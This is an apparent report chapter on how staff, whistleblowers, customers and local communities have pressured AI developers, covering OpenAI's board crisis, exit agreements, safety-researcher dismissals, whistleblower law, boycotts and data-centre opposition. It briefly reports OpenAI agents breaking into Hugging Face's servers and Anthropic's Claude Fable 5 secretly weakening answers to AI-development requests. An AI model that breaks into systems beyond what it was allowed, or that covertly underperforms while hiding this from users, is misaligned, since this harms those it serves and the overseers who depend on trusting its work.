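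This episode supports the threshold argument better than most in the AI industry. The staff demanded something the directors strongly wanted to refuse, threatened the company's existence, and won within days. The directors had no shares to protect, but they gave way because a nonprofit that controlled a company without staff could not have carried out its mission either.

Employees also had money at stake. They would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's silence were also reasons to sign, so the letter does not show how many people signed for each reason.

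The revolt shows that employees can defeat oversight as well as provide it. The board's job was to hold the chief executive to the nonprofit's mission, and the employees overruled the board. Safety had not prompted the dismissal, but a future board that wants to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes has to consider whether the staff will side with him. This makes the powers of OpenAI's foundation seem weaker in practice than on paper.

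Altman's supporters can reasonably reply that the directors had nearly destroyed the company without explaining why, and that the employees corrected a serious mistake. But Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, reported that experts still saw a risk of a brain drain after the employees' threat to leave had worked and Altman had returned.

### OpenAI and its president's super PAC, 2026

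The next large dispute at OpenAI was about politics. In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that its backers included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that it planned to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to the AI industry. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The politicians it opposed included Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

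Some OpenAI staff were on the other side. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the employees who gave the most to political causes donated hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Those sums were tiny compared with Brockman's, but they put the disagreement on the public record.

At a tense internal meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees also pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain how the company was connected to the super PAC Leading the Future. This account comes from a single unnamed employee who spoke to Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

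On 1 June OpenAI answered publicly with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans' support was personal, and that no outside political group represented OpenAI's views. It also criticised astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one. It was only a statement, but employees could now show it to congressional staff, as Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, noted.

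Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of the post before it was published. In a June thread on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, staff continued to challenge OpenAI's ties to the group. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) made the messages public in October. Brockman abandoned a plan to give another $25 million, according to International Business Times, which was summarising an Axios report.

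#### How much did the staff achieve?

According to Lovely's headline, the employees "forced" Brockman to back down. There is a good case for this, because Brockman dropped a specific payment after colleagues objected to his support for the group, and the payment was large enough for its absence to matter.

By June, however, the super PAC was also becoming an embarrassment. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, admitted that a contractor was behind several anonymous accounts on X that had posed as independent. Lehane was telling reporters that he disliked some of the group's tactics. Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars unspent, so another $25 million was less urgent than it had been at the start. Brockman might have held back for any of these reasons, and staff complaints might have made them harder to ignore.

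OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, and employees told the company they were disappointed. Within weeks it withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stricter bill that became the state's audit law. This went further than the June statement, because the law will require OpenAI to undergo outside audits it could otherwise have avoided.

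OpenAI also had a business reason to switch. Lehane wanted a few state laws to become the model for a single federal standard, and a company that endorses a bill can help shape what follows. Andreessen Horowitz, a rough comparison, was also linked to the super PAC, but a group it backed kept opposing SB 315. That difference fits the view that OpenAI's researchers influenced its decision, although an investor in many AI start-ups has different interests from a developer.

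The episode also showed how little the staff could check. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and he later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had ever provided money, though Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. Researchers at OpenAI can examine a model's behaviour directly, but they rely largely on executives and reporters to learn about the company's lobbying.

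### Advocacy on an ordinary working day

Most internal pressure never gets press coverage. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics, many of them current or former employees of technology companies. They found that progress usually depended on individuals with no authority to order a change. The paper calls these people "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to persuade engineers and product managers one at a time.

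Several ordinary features of company life worked against these employees. Ethics reviews often took place just before a launch, when any correction would mean missing the deadline. Managers judged products by metrics such as user engagement and wanted numerical evidence before accepting a recommendation that might lower those metrics, but little such evidence existed for fairness. Frequent reorganisations broke up the friendships and working relationships that employees relied on to persuade others. One interviewee described being very vocal about slowing development as "a risky thing to do".

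The more successful advocates got involved early and presented their concerns as product quality issues. This is sensible, but it favours problems that also hurt sales. It does not help someone who wants the company to give up a product that customers like.

The interviewees mostly dealt with fairness in ordinary software. Frontier developers now have safety teams with a written role in releases, which should make their work depend less on personal favours. But the pressure to launch is at least as strong, and a safety team that only advises can still lose the argument. Many interviewees wanted regulation, particularly with fines, because it would give managers a reason to listen to them. So a disclosure law that looks weak from outside may still help an employee who can say that the company would be breaking it.

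Most people with doubts do not raise them, so executives may hear no complaints even when employees have concerns. Researchers in Oslo surveyed 421 software developers in 2024, and more than half regretted the social effects of something they had worked on at their current company. Most would still go along with ethically questionable work, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

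Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, collected data on activism at technology companies since 2017. Where workers had protested over social issues, they were more likely to organise over matters such as pay and conditions six months to a year later. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that protest builds trust among participants and brings them into conflict with management. The statistical link cannot fully rule out that bad management causes both kinds of protest. If Tan and colleagues are right, a failed petition may still leave employees better able to organise the next one.

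### What weakens employees' position

Boag and colleagues classified 150 collective actions by technology workers up to 2021, and 73 of them were letters or petitions. Only 11 were protest strikes, and none involved a majority of a company's workers. In 2017 and 2018 a vocal 1–3% of the staff could sometimes win through publicity alone, but executives later learned that they could often wait out the letters and the bad press. In 2019 hundreds of employees at GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, asked it to drop a contract with the US immigration agency ICE. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but GitHub kept the contract.

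*Equity* ties employees to the company in two ways. Those who leave early lose shares they have not yet earned, and those who stay become poorer if a concession lowers the share price. The first tie matters less to people who are already rich. Andrew Tulloch decided to leave Meta although he had joined on a package reported to be worth up to $1.5 billion, and an Anthropic scientist left before his stock vested, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*. These two cases are unusual, so they are weak evidence about employees who need the money. The second tie probably matters more for a core demand such as slower training, because winning it could cost every employee money.

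Layoffs hurt ordinary engineers more than famous researchers. An employee who expects job cuts has good reason not to stand out, and a weak job market makes a threat to leave less believable. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) describes firings and mass layoffs as an increasingly common form of retaliation against organisers. A dismissal can also silence people who keep their jobs. In 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three then warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

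Hiring affects how likely employees are to object to a company's decisions. A company may prefer applicants who share its leaders' views, but the staff can also come to share those views because critics keep leaving. Anthropic's employees largely supported the same political side as their chief executive, whereas OpenAI's opposed their president. Agreement may mean that Anthropic's leaders already do what the staff want, but it also means that employees are less likely to notice a mistake they share with their leaders. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei worries that new recruits are joining Anthropic for the money rather than its mission. Such recruits might be less willing to risk their pay by objecting on principle.

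Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, sees signs that workers have resisted military projects less in recent years than they did over Maven. This could reflect weaker bargaining power or a change of opinion about defence work. The difference matters to anyone planning a campaign, because better organising could help with weak bargaining power but not much with a change of opinion.

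#### When AI does the research

Employees have power because the work stops or slows without them. The nine Google engineers could at least make their managers look for other people. If AI systems can write the code, run the experiments and suggest the next ones, a company loses less when a researcher leaves, and an AI agent may finish a task the same day an engineer refuses it.

The evidence on whether automation is weakening researchers' bargaining power is so far indirect. Axios found that some researchers fear it will, and already think the time in which their skills command a premium is running short. Developers are trying to automate the work. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was reported in July 2026 to be rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps to improve later AI. But the reports about Weng, Shazeer and Jumper show that companies were still competing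 hard for senior people that summer, which they would have had little reason to do if automation had made such researchers easy to replace.

Automation may make a senior researcher who directs hundreds of AI agents more valuable, at least for a while, because each of their decisions would affect more work. It may also make junior staff easier to do without. A small group would then hold most of the employees' power. Executives could satisfy its members individually and would worry less about a petition with thousands of names.

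When people did all the work on a project like Maven, dozens of them had to know about it, and any of them could object. A company that assigned most of the work to AI systems could limit knowledge of a controversial project to a handful of trusted staff. Employees who expect to lose influence this way have a reason to seek lasting rules, such as a written right to raise concerns with the board, while the company still needs their work.

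### Choosing how to object

An employee with a concern can start with a private memo to the person who makes the decision. A memo takes little effort, can include confidential detail, and lets an executive change course without appearing to lose. It works best early in a project and on a problem the executive may not have known about. But the recipient can ignore it without anyone noticing. A dated memo may still matter later as evidence that the company knew of the problem.

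An internal thread makes it more awkward for leaders to stay silent. Colleagues discover that others agree with them, and a leader who replies has to give everyone the same answer. The thread about Brockman's super PAC had these advantages. The main risk is a leak, which can put angry posts in a newspaper. A leak brings outside pressure, but it can also lead the company to restrict what staff may discuss or see.

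A petition shows how many people object, unlike a thread, where a few frequent posters can look like a crowd. Named signatures carry more weight than anonymous ones but expose the signers to more risk. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, too many for management to easily dismiss as a few malcontents. If few people sign, the company learns that it can safely refuse. Jane McAlevey, the labour organiser whose methods Boag and colleagues apply to technology companies, advises testing support with smaller actions first. A petition is also stronger if the signers have agreed what they will do if the company refuses.

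Refusing to do the work is the most forceful choice short of leaving. It can succeed with very few people if they hold critical positions, and it delays the project while the dispute lasts. It also gives the company the clearest grounds for dismissal. US labour law protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions, but gives much less protection to those who object to how a product will be used. Someone considering a refusal should first get legal advice and find out who else could do the task. They should also say exactly which work they will not do, because the company can agree to a specific request, such as not having to build a particular feature, but not to a general refusal to cooperate.

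McAlevey's rule for matching the method to the demand is "High concession costs require high power." A memo may be enough to get a test added before a release. To stop the release, employees would probably need a team the company cannot replace in time, or more colleagues than it could replace at all.

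## Employees who resign, speak out or are dismissed

Employees who resign publicly or disclose what the company knows inform outsiders who may be able to act on it, whereas managers can keep an internal complaint to themselves.

Outside critics mainly lack evidence, and a developer can dismiss most of them because they have never seen its test results or memos. Someone who worked there is harder to dismiss in this way. When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, he told colleagues in a farewell message that his research team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in a memo, according to Windows Central, which drew on a report in WIRED. Cunningham's message was only one person's opinion of his own team. The internal research that Frances Haugen copied at Facebook was much stronger evidence because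 it recorded the company's own findings.

Reporters rarely cover a risk that has existed for a year, but they usually cover the resignation of the person responsible for managing it. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly restated their commitment to safety that weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

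Disclosure can also create legal duties. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve documents it might otherwise delete, and an attorney general who receives one memo can demand related documents.

Employees who leave lose their salary, their unvested shares and their say in what the company releases next. They also lose access to its internal work, so what they know goes out of date quickly. A year later, the company may have replaced every model they worked on. A duty of confidentiality usually continues after the job ends, so a former employee may know exactly why a model is dangerous and still be unable to explain it in public.

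### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. It also barred them from revealing this promise. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Termination letters gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep it. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which employees of a private company turn their equity into cash, so a person might keep their stake but be unable to sell it.

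Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his equity was worth nearly $2 million, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he could discuss terms that those who signed were not allowed to mention.

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the agreements on 17 May. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Piper published company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, and Altman's signature was on some of them. This made his explanation harder to accept, though it did not prove he had read the relevant clauses.

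On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. The next month it said that former staff could take part in share sales on the same terms as current staff. They still had to protect confidential information.

There is unusually good evidence that the press reports caused this change. OpenAI had shown no sign of planning to drop the terms, and it backed down in two steps, each within about a day of an article.

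OpenAI conceded quickly because it had little to lose by doing so. It did not have to delay a model, spend money or give up anything to a competitor. By its own account it had never used the power to cancel equity, so it gave up only the threat. Some former employees would now criticise it, but the story had already done more damage than most of them could. Refusing would have made it harder to keep and recruit staff, since every current employee held equity under the same documents and could see that the company might one day threaten to cancel it. Researchers considering a job at OpenAI could see this too. The terms were also open to legal challenge, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

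Leike's resignation is a useful comparison because it happened at the same company in the same week and received similar attention. Part of his complaint was that safety researchers had struggled to get enough computing power. Giving them more would have left less for products. OpenAI answered him mainly with reassurance, and it dissolved his team. The cost model predicts this difference in how a company responds to a peripheral demand and to one that affects its main business.

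### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

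1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that a person has already earned.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise those concerns publicly as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

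The letter contained no new evidence of a particular danger. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to people who warn of problems early, but complained that the harms of language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". The signatories could answer that the agreements they objected to kept them from being more specific. Even so, a regulator can do much less with a general warning than with a document.

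Companies have adopted parts of the first two principles. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism, and in October 2024 it published a policy on how staff can raise concerns, including through an anonymous hotline. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. That October it added a similar promise to its safety framework, along with an anonymous channel for reporting breaches. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have endorsed the principles.

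No frontier developer appears to have accepted the principle that companies should tolerate employees publishing confidential information as a last resort. It is by far the riskiest of the four principles for a company, because the employee decides when other methods have failed. A company that accepted it would have to rely on the judgement of everyone with access to its secrets, some of whom might be mistaken or angry. Without it, though, the company decides how much the public can learn.

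### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI testing group that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

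According to the first reports, all three had shared confidential information with an outside safety group. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation.

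OpenAI denies this. The company said in a statement on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say publicly what each person had done.

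The researchers dispute the finding, and each gives a different account:

- *Korbak* says OpenAI told him, verbally and never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while the investigation was under way.
- *Balesni* was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people supported the work.
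- *Wang* says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Wang's account does not involve an outside group, so the early description of the case may not fit all three people. In their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information for a September article about a less monitorable model design, and argued that the article had damaged their own work. They had heard rumours about a shared board memo too, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

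The two sides may disagree more about which rules applied than about what happened. OpenAI could have had a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information without making clear what employees could tell an investigator it had invited. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, which leaves Korbak's account of his meeting neither confirmed nor specifically answered. The written policies in force that summer and the investigation's findings would help settle the dispute, but OpenAI has not published the findings. The two accounts still conflicted on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), and no independent finding appears to have followed by early December.

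In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI would have warned him instead of dismissing him if he had not sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

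Companies need to protect secrets, and people who work on safety can't be exempt from the rules. But if colleagues don't know which rule a person broke, they will avoid anything that resembles what that person did. For a safety team, that may include frank conversations with outside experts. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups. Clear guidance would take the company little effort and let it enforce the rules more fairly.

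### What the law protects

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is protected** | Employees responsible for managing the most serious risks | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **What they can report** | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security failures and serious public dangers |
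| **Whom they can tell** | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Managers, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, Congress, managers |
| **Main gap** | Most other staff, smaller harms, the press | Dangers that break no law, staff outside Europe | It is not law |

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the Right to Warn letter, because it protects employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. The danger must be specific and substantial and involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

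Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must update whoever makes a report monthly on any investigation, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. This makes part of the letter's second principle compulsory, but only for internal reports by employees the law covers. An engineer in another department who sees managers ignore a test result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected law-breaking.

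In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections were not the reason and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 makes proof easier, but it may not cover concerns like hers, because harm to children from an ordinary product would probably not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk.

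None of the American rules clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper or a group such as METR. Charlie Bullock, who works on US policy at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote after the OpenAI dismissals that he knew of no law covering disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably should not be one. Such a law could let an employee give valuable secrets to any private group that said it worked on safety, even one that might not be able to keep them secure. But government officials may lack the expertise to understand a technical warning, or may want the company to be less cautious, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. A compromise would be to protect disclosures to a short list of approved organisations that meet security standards.

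The EU's whistleblower directive goes further. It protects employees who go public after reporting a breach to the authorities if nobody has taken appropriate action, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. However, most frontier AI researchers work in the United States, and the directive probably would not protect someone employed and dismissed in San Francisco.

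Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would stop employers from using contracts to take these rights away. Someone who lost their job could complain to the Labor Department, later go to court, and win reinstatement and double their lost pay. Congress had still not passed such a law in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to widen the proposals it was considering.

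Older federal laws also offer some protection. Trade secrets law gives immunity to people who report suspected law-breaking in confidence to the government or a lawyer. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, its employees have had the protection that staff of public companies receive when they report that investors have been misled. This could help an employee who reports that a company described its models as safer than its own tests suggested. But because it protects warnings about fraud, it would not cover a warning about a danger that the company was creating but had honestly disclosed to investors.

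A potential whistleblower should therefore see a lawyer before choosing whom to tell. An employee who can be protected for sending a memo to the attorney general can be dismissed for giving the same memo to a reporter.

### Whether careful people should stay

The usual argument against resigning is that it leaves less careful people in charge. OpenAI's record in 2024 gives this argument some support. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by that August. Kokotajlo told Fortune that people trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", while the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was suitable to publish. If he was right, each departure made it harder for the remaining researchers to object.

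But these changes may have caused the resignations as well as followed from them. Kokotajlo said that his own concerns had begun before the board crisis of November 2023. A safety team that is losing influence will also lose members, and it is hard to tell how much more influence it would have kept if they had stayed. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left after the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, so his departure can't have caused the merger.

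Hirschman's account of voice and exit implies that a believable threat to leave protects the people who stay. A resignation makes managers take the next objection more seriously if they know why the person left and think others might follow. Someone who gives a vague reason for leaving, such as spending time with family, does little for their former colleagues.

Employees usually have more influence when they threaten to leave than when they leave. OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023 by threatening to resign together, and hardly any of them had to go. Leike did resign, and OpenAI disbanded his team. Once someone has left, conceding won't undo the loss, so the company has little reason to do it unless it hopes to prevent further resignations. A group that wants to change a decision should therefore say what it wants, and by when, while its members still work there.

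Whether an employee does more good by staying depends partly on how differently their replacement would act. A researcher who can delay a release, and whose successor would probably approve it, loses a lot of influence by leaving. Someone whose advice the company has ignored for a year loses much less and may do more good outside. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, hoped to do so when he left in October 2024 to work with fewer constraints. People who join a more careful competitor, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic, also strengthen that company, although their work may speed up the race between the two companies.

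Employees who stay may keep putting off resignation, because they can always find a reason to wait for a more important decision. To guard against this, they can write down in advance what would make them leave, such as the release of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests, and share that list with a colleague. Regular access to outside reviewers could make staying more useful. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

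## Customers, protesters and local communities

Regulators and senior researchers each hold a specific power over a developer, but members of the public mostly have to act together to influence it, as customers, critics, neighbours or voters.

### Lost custom

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Users complained on Reddit that the change had disrupted their routines, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours. Altman announced on X the following Tuesday that GPT-4o was back, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after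 user complaints* (2025).

OpenAI gave up very little by bringing the model back. It still had the model and was also selling it to software developers, and no rival gained from the decision. If the company refused, it risked losing monthly subscriptions, and it could count the cancellations as they came in.

The users had only won a delay, however. Altman had said that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to newer models. Users protested again, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day. That could be around 800,000 people. But keeping the model now had drawbacks for OpenAI, because critics had called a version of it sycophantic and it was the model at issue in the Raine family's lawsuit.

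The QuitGPT boycott began in January 2026 and asked customers to leave ChatGPT for political reasons. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, the organisers objected to Greg Brockman's political donations and to the US immigration agency's use of a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model. The boycott grew much larger at the end of February, when the government blacklisted Anthropic and, within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon.

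The campaign's own totals are hard to interpret. TechRadar gave an early figure of 17,000 pledges. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* repeated a claim of more than 700,000 but noted that nobody had independently verified it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reported that the claim had reached 2.5 million signatures by early March. These figures probably count different things, and people who never paid for ChatGPT can also sign a pledge.

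Customers' measured behaviour did change, at least briefly. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reported that Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295% on 28 February, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. That could still be a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app on a given day, a 295% rise means that about four in 1,000 did. Downloads fell 13%.

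If all 700,000 people had been paying $20 a month and actually cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, less than 1% of the $20 billion in annual revenue it was earning by the end of 2025. They would have made up about 1.4% of the roughly 50 million paying subscribers that OpenAI reported in February 2026. Its weekly users rose from about 900 million that month to 1.2 billion in September. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and countries during the quarter of the boycott.

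OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, but its market share is poor evidence of that. Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that ChatGPT was already losing ground to Google's Gemini in early February, before the Pentagon deal. Like the advertisers who left Facebook in 2020, the people who quit ChatGPT were too few to do much financial damage.

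The anger helped to change the Pentagon deal. Within days Altman said that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI kept the contract but added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycotters can claim only part of the credit, because OpenAI's own staff were also objecting.

### Damaged reputation

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic wrote in one paragraph that when people used Fable for advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, the company would deliberately weaken the model's answers without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

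Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company feared speeding up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards. Critics objected mostly to the secrecy, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had interfered. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". A former Anthropic research leader also criticized it. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected more broadly that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

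Anthropic gave way the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Fable now visibly hands such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and software developers receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended it partly on national security grounds. The change gave critics who wanted openness what they had asked for, but it did not meet Howard's demand.

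Lost sales can hardly explain such a fast reversal, because the policy affected so little traffic. But AI researchers advise colleagues on which models to use, and Anthropic would like to hire some of these researchers. The company had also filed for its stock market listing about a week earlier, and it presents itself as unusually trustworthy. Anthropic could end the accusation of deceit without giving up the policy's main purpose.

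Another complaint about Fable shows the limits of this kind of pressure. Anthropic stores what users type for up to 30 days, and for up to two years if it suspects a violation. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model for this reason, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic kept the storage requirement when it dropped the secrecy. Its new safety classifiers needed the stored data, and it had relied on those classifiers when it decided the model was safe to release.

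### Blocking construction

Unlike an angry customer, a local government can legally stop a developer from building a data centre by refusing permission. Opponents of data centres have often used this power. The most detailed counts come from Relae and from Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security firm. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports Relae's figures. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers January to March, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the project's count for the following quarter.

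| Period in 2026 | US projects | Planned investment | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Projects that opponents blocked or delayed |
| April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Projects that opponents blocked or delayed |
| July to September | 16 | $64 billion | Projects stopped outright |

The last row leaves out delays, so it does not show that opposition declined. By Relae's measure, the number of stopped projects rose to 16, from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and ruled out four through zoning bans. The developers withdrew the other five.

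These counts may give opponents too much credit. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) found that Data Center Watch's first report included projects with permit problems and projects that companies had withdrawn and proposed again nearby. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and grid equipment shortages alongside community opposition. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, knew of only nine cancelled projects in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

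Construction has also continued at a record pace. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that the main North American markets had about 7,500 megawatts of capacity under construction in the first half of 2026, a quarter more than a year earlier, and that tenants had already reserved 80% of it. A town that rejects a data centre may therefore just move it to another town, although finding a new site causes delays that AI developers badly want to avoid.

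Opponents of data centres have begun to win restrictions across larger areas. In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. S&P Global reports that 14 other states considered bills to ban or delay data centres. Six of the bills had failed by July, and a governor had vetoed another. Also in July, the data centre company QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre project in Virginia after years of planning and a fight with residents.

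Developers have responded mostly with promises about electricity and water. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates that covered the full cost of its power, to return more water than it used, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. OpenAI said it would pay its own way on energy. In February Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres needed and cover price increases they caused for other customers. In March several large technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a pledge at the White House to protect households from higher bills.

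These promises directly address what residents ask for, and they cost much less than a long delay. But setting electricity rates takes a utility commission or a contract with the power company, not just a pledge. The promises also do not change the speed of AI development, which most residents were not asking for.

### Marches and hunger strikes

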